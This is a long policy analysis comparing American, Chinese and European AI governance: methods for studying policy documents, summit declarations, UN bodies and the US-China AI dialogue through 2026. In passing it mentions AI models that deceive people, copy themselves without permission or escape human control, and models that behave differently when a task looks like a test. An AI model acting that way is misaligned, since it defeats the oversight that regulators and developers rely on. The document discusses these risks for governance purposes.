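The American terms with published frequencies make up about 1,900 of roughly 2,000 tokens, so most ordinary words must have been removed before the counting began. The window of fifteen remaining tokens therefore probably covers far more text than a clause, and two words could count as neighbours when they are several sentences apart.

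The texts differ in type as well as origin, since the AI Act is a product law and Biden's order gave instructions to agencies. The four Chinese terms with the highest eigenvector centrality are "generation/synthesis", "identifier", "content" and "add". They probably come mostly from a single rule on labelling AI-generated content. The EU also requires such labels, and a European rule that covered only labelling would produce a similar cluster of words.

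The American network is also out of date, because it shows how officials wrote about AI under Biden. Its most frequent term is "automated system", and neither "dominance" nor "race" is among the terms listed.

Better numbers would still not show that the conceptions are incommensurable, because people can associate a word with different things and still understand each other. The word "fire" appears near "hose" in a fire brigade's manual and near "claim" in an insurance policy, but a firefighter and an insurer can agree on whether a house burned down.

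Regulators can also convert some of their procedures into one another's terms quite easily. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* includes deadlines for reporting accidents in its comparison. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer has two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. New York's law allows 72 hours to report a safety incident. China's guidelines on generative AI emergencies sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. These rules are specific enough that negotiators would know what they disagreed about. The paper finds that governments are converging on frontier safety policies, in which developers commit in advance to safeguards for dangerous capabilities, and recommends that China require them.

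### Reading the documents by hand

Siddiqui and colleagues read their documents, some of which came from companies, in the original languages. They coded the documents by hand, comparing each passage with a fixed list of categories adapted from AGORA, the archive of AI laws and policies, and marking the categories that fit. For example, a passage requiring a developer to explain how an algorithm reaches decisions would count as transparency, and one about systems that fail in unusual conditions would count as reliability.

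They used this coding to compare the risks and proposed ways of governing AI in each country's documents, then graded the overlap in each category. Overlap was strong or moderate in areas including algorithmic transparency, system reliability, the involvement of many different groups in governance, and the use of AI to improve safety. Privacy was the only major risk category with less than moderate overlap.

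Guo and Zhang's figures are consistent with the exception for privacy. "Privacy" is one of the best-connected terms in their American network, with links to 17 others, but it is not among the Chinese terms they list. The difference may be partly due to vocabulary, because Chinese rules usually refer to "personal information", which segmentation software could split into two words.

A human reader can recognise a concern however the drafters phrased it, which is a real advantage over counting words. But readers differ, and Siddiqui and colleagues reported no formal measure of how consistently they coded. The usual measure for two coders is Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance would produce:

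kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 80% of passages and would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

Coders can disagree a good deal even on simple decisions. In *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of what the world's largest companies report about AI risks, coders decided whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk. Agreement between pairs of coders (kappa) ranged from 0.43 to 0.72. Grading the overlap between two countries' documents in two languages takes more judgement, so other readers might well have graded some of Siddiqui and colleagues' categories higher or lower.

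The sample has about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, so a given risk has more chances to appear in the Chinese set. A danger mentioned in one or two of about thirty Chinese texts is not necessarily a national priority.

The sample is also old, because Siddiqui and colleagues gathered the documents in April 2024, before TC260 published any version of its AI Safety Governance Framework and before Trump returned to office. Like Guo and Zhang, they relied partly on Biden's order. A new sample would have more Chinese material on loss of control and much less American material on discrimination, so the overlap on some risks could now be smaller.

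### How both studies can be right

Siddiqui and colleagues measured whether a concern is present in each country's documents, while Guo and Zhang tried to measure how each government organises it. Suppose an American and a Chinese document both warn about unreliable chatbots. The American one tells developers to test how the chatbot performs under stress, while the Chinese one tells them to file the chatbot with the internet regulator. A hand-coder would correctly record a shared concern, and a word map would also be correct in placing "reliability" near different words for each country.

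Checking whether a document mentions a risk is easier than judging how fully it treats that risk. But recording only whether a risk appears can make documents look more alike than they are, because a passing mention counts the same as a whole chapter. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) covers 684 American federal documents on AI and also grades how fully each one treats a risk. Most of the documents that mention a risk give it only limited detail.

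Schoch's 2026 dissertation, *No Fate But What We Make*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion to Guo and Zhang, who found shared words with different meanings. Schoch used software to compare the wording and meaning of 37 documents from the United States, the EU, China and international organisations, dated 2016 to 2024. The documents used different words, but their meanings were increasingly similar, particularly on AI safety, ethical principles and the need for standards. Schoch concluded that policy coordination may be easier than the wording implies. However, software that measures similarity of meaning tends to rate two passages as close if they are about the same subject, even when they require different things of a developer, so the result is better evidence of shared subjects than of compatible rules.

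Siddiqui and colleagues' findings would be most useful to a diplomat choosing topics for a first meeting. Guo and Zhang's argument becomes relevant later, when negotiators have to write down what a developer must do. Neither study examined negotiations, so they can't show whether differences between documents cause talks to fail.

### Collecting what leaders say

For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements instead of coding whole documents. For China, they began by searching for *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. This led them to other search terms, such as those for "existential risk" and "alignment". They prioritized officials, senior academics and people likely to advise governments, and used a similar procedure for the United States.

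Besides shared worries about AGI and loss of control, the researchers found people in both China and the United States who feared an intelligence explosion. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic by default. US Representative Beyer argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to ignore. One difference the researchers noted was the Chinese concern with political content.

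Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so an official who dismissed the idea would not appear in their collection. The collection can therefore show that worries about extreme risks exist, but not how common they are. Wasil and Durgin say that their approach was subjective and not meant to be systematic.

Many of the people the paper quotes don't speak for a government either. The American section includes Senate testimony from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. One of the most official Chinese statements in the paper is TC260's 2024 warning about long-term risks, which the drafters of the national standard later left out.

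### Narratives and local plans

Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026), in *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, used American, Chinese and European strategy papers to reconstruct and compare the stories that governments tell about AI. They expect the race between the United States and China to intensify, with the EU mostly a bystander that tries to set international norms. They also find that the room for cooperation varies from one aspect of AI to another, which a single score for convergence or divergence would hide.

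In *How national narratives drive AI policy*, Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026) are closer to Guo and Zhang. They argue that policies diverge because of deeper national stories about identity and the role of government, as well as economic interests, and that this divergence hinders cooperation. But they recommend looking for narrow technical areas where governments have the same needs, which would make little sense if the governments' ideas of AI had nothing in common.

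The result also depends on whose documents one reads. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Beyond the AI Cold War* describes a study of 200 American and Chinese policy documents that compared regions as well as countries. The study compared California and Virginia with Beijing and Guangdong, and Montana and South Dakota with the poorer Chinese regions of Qinghai and Ningxia, and found common ground among local governments. This is plausible, since a provincial official and a state governor may both want data centres and jobs, but it is weak evidence of agreement on frontier risks, because local governments are mostly not responsible for them.

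Simple counts can mislead too. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025) reports that cross-border data flows account for 32.6% of the EU's mentions of global matters, and that binding legislation accounts for 37.9% of China's mentions of regulatory approaches. Because these percentages have different denominators, they don't show that China cares more about legislation than the EU does about data.

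### What a better study would do

A better study would compare documents of the same kind and period. It could compare America's 2025 AI Action Plan with China's AI Plus opinions and the EU's AI Continent Action Plan, all published within about five months of each other. For binding rules, it could compare the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models with California's SB 53 and China's measures on generative AI.

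It would also need a baseline from within each country. If Biden's order and Trump's plan differed as much as an American and a Chinese document, the researchers would learn more about changes of government than about national conceptions of AI. Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, built part of such a comparison at Japan's AI Safety Institute. They sorted ten policy documents into 15 fixed categories of safety activity and scored the documents' similarity in each category from 0 to 5. Three experts compared the research agenda of Britain's AI Security Institute with both Biden's order and Trump's plan.

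The experts scored ten documents, none of them Chinese. Their scores were generally close together, but the experts had all started from the same machine-written summaries, which probably made agreement easier. Scores from five language models differed from the experts' by one to two points on average, so researchers should not yet leave this work to a single model.

At least two people should code each document independently, in its original language, and publish their kappa, a measure of how well they agree. They should also record how much a government does about each danger. On a simple scale, a danger could score 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is mentioned, 2 if the document explains how the harm would happen, 3 if developers have a duty to address it, and 4 if that duty comes with a defined test. China's national standard would score 4 on political content and 0 on biological weapons. The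 EU would score 3 on biological weapons.

Documents alone can't show whether officials mean incompatible things by "safety". Researchers could test this more directly by giving regulators in Brussels, Washington and Beijing the same thirty short descriptions of AI incidents and asking which ones a developer should have to report. One might describe a model that copies itself to an outside server, and another a chatbot that insults a head of state. If the regulators agreed on most of the cases, their different vocabularies would matter little in practice. If they didn't, negotiators would know which cases an agreement had to spell out.

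## Summit declarations and United Nations talks

Governments have issued a joint declaration at each of the four main AI summits since 2023. In the first, they warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable models. In the latest, issued in New Delhi in February 2026, they wrote almost entirely about sharing AI's benefits. The EU signed all four, while the United States and China signed three each.

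| Summit | Typical phrase | Endorsed by | Notable absences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU | None |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | "evade human oversight" | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | "narrow the inequalities" | Nearly 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | United States, Britain |
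| New Delhi, February 2026 | "benefits are shared by humanity" | 90 countries and the EU | None |

### From catastrophic harm to shared benefits

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) is mainly about "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day. The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and expected harm from both deliberate misuse and models that don't follow human intent. They also mentioned bias, privacy and help for developing countries, so each government could find its own concerns in the text.

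China signed the Bletchley Declaration, but it was not listed as a participant in the second day's meeting on testing AI models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU, who met the main Western AI companies. The same ten countries and the EU later signed the leaders' text at Seoul, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024).

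Ministers from a larger group were more specific about the dangers of AI at Seoul than any summit has been since. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) describes models that could help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could deceive people or copy themselves without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds above which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement. Beijing does not appear to have explained why. One possible reason is that the ministers wanted safety institutes to share evaluation data, and China had no such institute at the time.

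The Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) did not include the thresholds. Its signatories praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul, then set out priorities such as access to AI, jobs, energy use and avoiding market concentration. They used the word "risks" once, about the integrity of information.

The United States and Britain both refused to sign, apparently for opposite reasons. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A British minister gave the same explanation to a member of the House of Lords five months later (Twycross, 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research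 body, found it hard to identify what the government disagreed with in the statement.

The American government gave no official reason for refusing to sign the Paris statement, but the Law Gazette suggests a possible explanation in Vice President Vance's summit speech, which warned against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". DW reports that he also said countries buying cheap technology from authoritarian states would be chaining themselves to a "master" that wanted to seize their information infrastructure. The statement contained no regulatory regime, so if Vance's speech explains the refusal, Washington was objecting more to the direction of the talks than to any obligation in the text.

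A year later both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). It does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". Its one short passage on security recommends "industry-led voluntary measures", among other things. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration.

Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration in 2025 on the grounds that it had too little on national security and global governance. That reason is less convincing because Britain later signed the New Delhi declaration, which has even less on both. Britain may have been reluctant to sign in Paris without the United States, though the government did not say so.

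The American endorsement was notable after Paris, as Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* points out, but it committed the United States to almost nothing. The signatories promised to respect national sovereignty and did not mention the UN. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft sent to European delegations nine days before the declaration's official date, is nearly identical to the final version, so the wording was not a late compromise at the summit.

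The list of supporters kept growing after the summit. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations when it was published, and the ministry's list now has 90 countries. Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Israel, China and the United States all support the text, which suggests that it is unlikely to constrain any of them.

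### China's global proposals

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In it, China called for human control over AI, tests graded by level of risk, and discussions within the UN about a new international institution. It also said all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposed technological monopolies and exclusive blocs. This last point obviously applied to the United States, which had tightened its chip restrictions the day before.

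The initiative became more useful to Beijing when the United States did not sign the Paris statement. China Daily (2025) quickly cited analysts who thought this had made the initiative more relevant.

In July 2025, three days after Trump released his AI Action Plan, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 points. One covers safety, and others cover digital infrastructure, AI use in industry, data, energy, technical standards and help for developing countries. The mix resembles China's domestic AI Plus policy more than it resembles the Seoul statement.

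Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the same conference in Shanghai. He warned of an emerging AI "monopoly" before an audience that included many delegates from developing countries, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The proposal included training, research partnerships and shared open-source models.

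On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia and Cuba. The Russian news agency Sputnik reported that eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania.

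China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). China was the first of the now 38 founding members to do so, and the organisation is not yet fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organisation's declared aims include steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". It is still unclear how much it will work on safety, but Beijing has named practical partnerships and support for developing countries as priorities.

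The organisation fits slightly awkwardly with China's position that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI, which a foreign ministry spokesman repeated in September 2026 (Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026)). The new body operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026)) and has its headquarters in Shanghai. China can point out that the founding agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter and that Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. A separate organisation gives China, as host, more influence over staff, agenda and membership than it would have at a UN body in New York or Geneva.

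### Why access counts as governance

If AI's value lies in its use, a country that cannot use it misses the main benefit. Under the application framing, AI governance should therefore address shortages of chips, data and engineers. Those shortages are mainly a development problem under the risk-object framing, where governance means deciding what developers must test and what they may not sell.

Developing countries have practical reasons to prefer the broader meaning. No company in Tanzania trains frontier models, so a threshold for severe risk would require nothing of Tanzanian developers. A training course or a model that handles Swahili well could help a Tanzanian hospital within a year. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) reports that China is offering developing countries 5,000 places in specialised AI training. It also presents the new organisation as a way to give them more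 of a voice.

China did not create the demand for help with building AI capacity. More than 140 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on the subject, which the UN General Assembly adopted in July 2024. But China has an interest in meeting this demand, because countries that learn on Chinese models may later buy Chinese services and support Chinese technical standards.

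The United States competes for the same countries. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) called adoption "the critical bottleneck" and said that a lack of finance and technical skill held developing countries back. He offered export financing, help for local technology companies and a "Tech Prosperity Corps", a new Peace Corps initiative that will place technical volunteers in countries importing American AI. Chinese officials could agree with his diagnosis, but they present access to AI as a matter of governance, while the Americans present it as trade and development aid.

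Developing countries don't have to choose a side yet. Brazil, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Tanzania have signed the agreement on China's organisation and endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. In NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, describes India as the country that most confidently rejects the view of AI as a race between the United States and China.

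Frontier models can harm countries that don't train them, and a poor country might have fewer vaccines and hospital beds to deal with an engineered virus. Developing countries therefore have a stake in frontier safety, but capacity-building is easier to deliver and easier for voters to see.

### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on civilian AI. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. No more than two may have the same nationality. Each year they summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without prescribing policy.

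The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss how to govern AI. It was first held in Geneva in July 2026, and the next meeting is due in New York in 2027. Its agenda covers safe and trustworthy AI, as well as gaps in capacity, human rights, open-source models and ways to make national rules work together. The chairs summarise the discussion, but participants do not negotiate binding rules.

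Neither body can order a developer to do anything. The United States nevertheless voted against the panel's membership in February 2026, calling the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. China and most European governments voted in favour.

### The American rejection of global rules

Kratsios told the New Delhi summit later that month, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that "centralized control" would prevent AI from leading to a better future and that governance must be local. He accused the Global Dialogue, which had not yet met, of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". He did support domestic rules for particular uses and sectors.

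Trump repeated the rejection in his UN speech in September 2026 and at the Shenzhen meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in November. But he has agreed to direct talks with Beijing. He also called for cooperation on "super intelligence" at the Shenzhen meeting, according to EconoTimes's summary of the Chinese foreign ministry's account.

A reasonable version of the American argument is that global rules are slow to change, and a bad one could entrench large companies or help authoritarian governments control speech. This is a good reason to oppose a powerful international regulator, but a weaker reason to oppose a panel that summarises research. The administration may fear that weak bodies will gain powers later, which sometimes happens.

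One would expect this position from the race framing, but Trump's view of the UN might have led to the same vote whatever he thought AI was. Brookings points out that he has also criticised and left international organisations that have nothing to do with AI.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, wants talks with the United States to go beyond an exchange of views. In October 2026 he called on both countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). His proposal is close to what President Trump says he will not accept.

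### Europe's position

European governments support nearly every forum. France hosted the Paris summit, and Spain and Costa Rica led the drafting of the UN resolution on the panel and dialogue. At the summit, French President Emmanuel Macron agreed with the Americans about cutting red tape but said regulation was still needed, according to DW.

The EU prefers binding law based on rights. In September 2024 it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that commits governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use or regulate AI. Britain and the Biden administration also signed, but China did not.

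The EU has signed declarations that contain little of its approach. Signatories in Paris wanted AI to be "human rights based", but the New Delhi declaration mentions neither human rights nor risk, the two ideas on which much of the AI Act rests. The EU could endorse it without giving up much because the Act applies in Europe regardless of summit declarations. European signatures are therefore weak evidence that a declaration matches European priorities.

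### A report that sorts risks by how they happen

The participants at Bletchley also backed what became the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on general-purpose AI chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes its purpose as giving policymakers a shared understanding of the science. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

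Bengio and more than 100 other experts sort risks by how the harm comes about:

- **Malicious use:** someone uses AI to do harm, for example in a cyberattack, a fraud or the development of a biological weapon.
- **Malfunctions:** the AI itself fails, by giving unreliable answers or by escaping human control.
- **Systemic risks:** widespread use changes society, for example by reducing employment or making people too dependent on AI.

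This grouping avoids several of the arguments over words. A scientist can put a danger in the right group without deciding whether a cyberattack is a matter of safety or security, or whether a model counts as AGI. The Chinese glossary entry that counts terrorists' access to weapons knowledge as "loss of control" would no longer cause confusion, because such access clearly belongs under malicious use. The experts also describe evidence and possible safeguards without recommending particular policies, so a government can accept the findings and keep its own rules.

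The method isn't entirely neutral. The experts cover only general-purpose AI, which leaves out most of the specialised systems that the EU calls high-risk, such as a simple tool for ranking job applicants. China's concern with ideological security has no category of its own, although propaganda campaigns appear under malicious use. Still, most of the dangers on the Chinese, European and American lists fit into the three groups.

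More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, Britain and the EU, backed the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The United States declined to back it, although it had backed the first edition. The report's risk categories had barely changed, so a disagreement over definitions is unlikely to explain the American decision. The American government had changed between the two editions, and the new administration disliked international work on AI risk in general.

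### What breadth cost

The number of countries endorsing the summit declaration more than tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, and the number from Africa rose from three to twelve. Over the same period, references to severe dangers disappeared from the declarations. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the New Delhi week as strong on investment and weaker on binding commitments. The larger membership may have diluted the agenda.

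India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda signed the Seoul ministerial statement, which has passages on biological weapons and models that copy themselves. Their signatures are evidence that these countries were willing to name frontier risks as long as the text also covered innovation and inclusion, which the Seoul statement did at length. India later hosted a summit whose declaration named none of these risks.

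A better explanation is that the hosts chose different subjects and US policy changed. The Biden administration had promoted the language on severe risks, but the Trump administration would probably have refused to sign it in 2026, even in a group of only ten countries.

The dilution did mean losing a plan that ministers had made at Seoul to define thresholds by a deadline. No later summit declaration took it up. Some of the work continued in companies' safety policies and in the EU's Code of Practice, but neither gives governments a common threshold.

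Narrow meetings had a different drawback, in that they left countries out. Most countries without a frontier developer lost little by missing the Bletchley talks on testing, because they had no models to test. China's absence mattered much more, because a threshold for dangerous models needs the agreement of the few governments whose companies could cross it. China had the most developers outside the United States, but it was not part of the 2024 plan to set one.

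Open-weight models complicate this because people can download and misuse them in a country that attended none of the meetings. Governments would need a broad agreement to deal with that misuse, but a small group could agree on tests before release, provided that it included both the United States and China.

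## Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held one round of formal talks on AI under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. The talks resumed under President Trump in September 2026, when the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither appears to have published a definition of an incident.

### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold the Geneva talks when they met in California in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Tarun Chhabra, a technology official at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which also included officials from economic and technology agencies.

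The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of the most advanced systems, and said beforehand that their export controls were not up for negotiation. The Chinese delegation protested American restrictions on Chinese AI anyway, and argued that the UN should be the main channel for governing the technology. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

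Neither government has officially explained why no second round followed. After Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing in August 2024, the Chinese foreign ministry said another round would take place at an appropriate time. Trump's return to office in January 2025 accounts for the lack of talks after that date, but not in the eight months before it. A likely reason is that neither side expected to gain much. Washington would not discuss chips, the subject Beijing cared about most. Beijing sent a diplomat responsible for relations with America, which suggests that it saw the talks partly as a way to manage those relations.

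### The statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi agreed on one point about AI when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming the need for humans to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States had already made the same commitment with Britain and France in 2022, but China had never made it publicly.

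The leaders could agree on this without a shared view of whether AI is a tool, a product or a path to superintelligence, because the statement restricts a decision about weapons, whatever kind of software is involved. It also required little of either government, since few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine.

Nobody can verify the statement from outside, and it does not cover AI that interprets radar signals or recommends a response. A president with five minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would have only formal control. Experts from the two countries had disagreed earlier that year about what "meaningful human control" over weapons involves, in glossaries that Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS published.

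### Beijing, May 2026

According to Fudan University, the Wall Street Journal reported on 6 May 2026 that the two governments were considering an official AI dialogue, in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. A week later Trump arrived in Beijing for a state visit, the first by an American president in nine years.

Trump's account of the visit was vaguer than the Chinese one. "We talked about possibly working together for guardrails", he told reporters on the flight home, according to QOSHE's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails with Xi* (2026). Asked which ones, he answered, "guardrails that we talk about all the time". Four days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Specialists at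 Stanford's DigiChina discussed the "uncertain promise" of the new channels in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent met He Lifeng, the vice-premier in charge of economic policy, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York on 20 September. Reuters had reported in July that talks would take place before Xi's visit to Washington and would be the first on AI under Trump (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026)). After the meeting, Bessent said that the two countries now had a dialogue on AI and that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how the system would work (Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*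 (2026)).

Relations were poor at the time. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Beijing called the accusation groundless. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS, quoted by Lim and Kok, argues that an alert system does not require the two countries to trust each other, only to acknowledge that both are vulnerable. He says it would need named contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents.

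Trump had low expectations for his summit with Xi. On 24 September he said that superintelligence would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Xi's remarks that day don't fit Trump's account of China's position well. Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), and proposed that the two countries "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI".

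Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). Beijing gave its own account the next day.

### Two accounts of one agreement

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and the State Council on the outcome of the Washington summit. The last row of the table comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and, for China, from CNA.

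| Point | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
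| Alert channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Choice of term | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | China "respects" the American term and "attaches importance" to it |

Apart from the last row, the accounts match almost phrase for phrase. Officials probably negotiated one text, and each side then used its own name for the technology. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also uses only "AI" in reporting the agreement. The phrase "next exchange" in both texts implies an earlier one, presumably the meeting in New York.

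The governments contradict each other on whether Xi accepted the new term. The evidence for China's account is stronger, because Chinese officials kept saying "AI" in the announcement and afterwards. On 28 September, Guo, the foreign ministry spokesman, was asked whether the dialogue was enough to govern AI globally. He said China was willing to continue the "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)) and repeated that the UN should be the main channel.

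This need not affect what the channel covers, since the American order that renamed AI kept the old legal definition. But people may read "SI incidents" in the older sense of superintelligence, which would limit the channel to machines that don't yet exist. Journalists have already merged the two terms. *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes, 2026) uses one word, while *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) keeps the White House's two. An agreement could avoid the problem by stating which systems it covers, whatever they are called.

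### Bessent's speech

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, in remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He confirmed the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement "firmly in command".

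The part about testing was new, since the September texts mention only views on risks and benefits, which diplomats can exchange without knowing much about AI. To compare tests, the governments would need to send people who run them, such as staff from CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They would also have to decide how much to reveal, because a detailed test for dangerous hacking skills shows what a government's experts know about hacking. It would be easier to share general methods, such as ways to check whether a model behaves differently when a task looks like a test.

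### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. There are several accounts of what they said about AI, but the accounts are difficult to combine.

The Chinese embassy in Washington reported that Xi called for closer communication and coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) summarises the embassy's account and notes that the account contains no specific new rules. It also cites a Reuters report that Trump told Fox News both leaders supported safety regulations and would work on reasonable rules. Trump was probably speaking before the meeting. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026), dated 19 November, says Fox broadcast the interview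 live from Shenzhen "last night", which would have been the morning of the 19th in China.

Trump then told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He reportedly added that "we didn't get into the definition". The site's summary connects this remark to superintelligence, but the article connects it to the word "minimum".

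The wording is not reliable either. The same article quotes Trump's opening remarks to Xi as describing "a relationship that was very unbalanced" and China's "limitless demand" for farm products. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) instead quotes "a very lopsided relationship" and an "insatiable appetite". BigGo Finance also converts its dollar figures into yen, so the quotations may have been translated into Japanese and back. The remark is therefore poor evidence that the leaders discussed superintelligence without settling what it meant. A safer conclusion is that they did not specify the guardrails.

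Bessent described a firmer result on CNBC the next day, saying the leaders had agreed to keep humans "involved" whenever AI makes a military decision and not to let it act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This covers more than the 2024 statement, which was only about nuclear weapons, but it may require less. Keeping a human "involved" is weaker than keeping a human in control, since an officer who presses a button whenever the software prompts it is involved. The limit on autonomous action also applies only to "major" actions, which Bessent did not define, so it might not cover a single drone strike.

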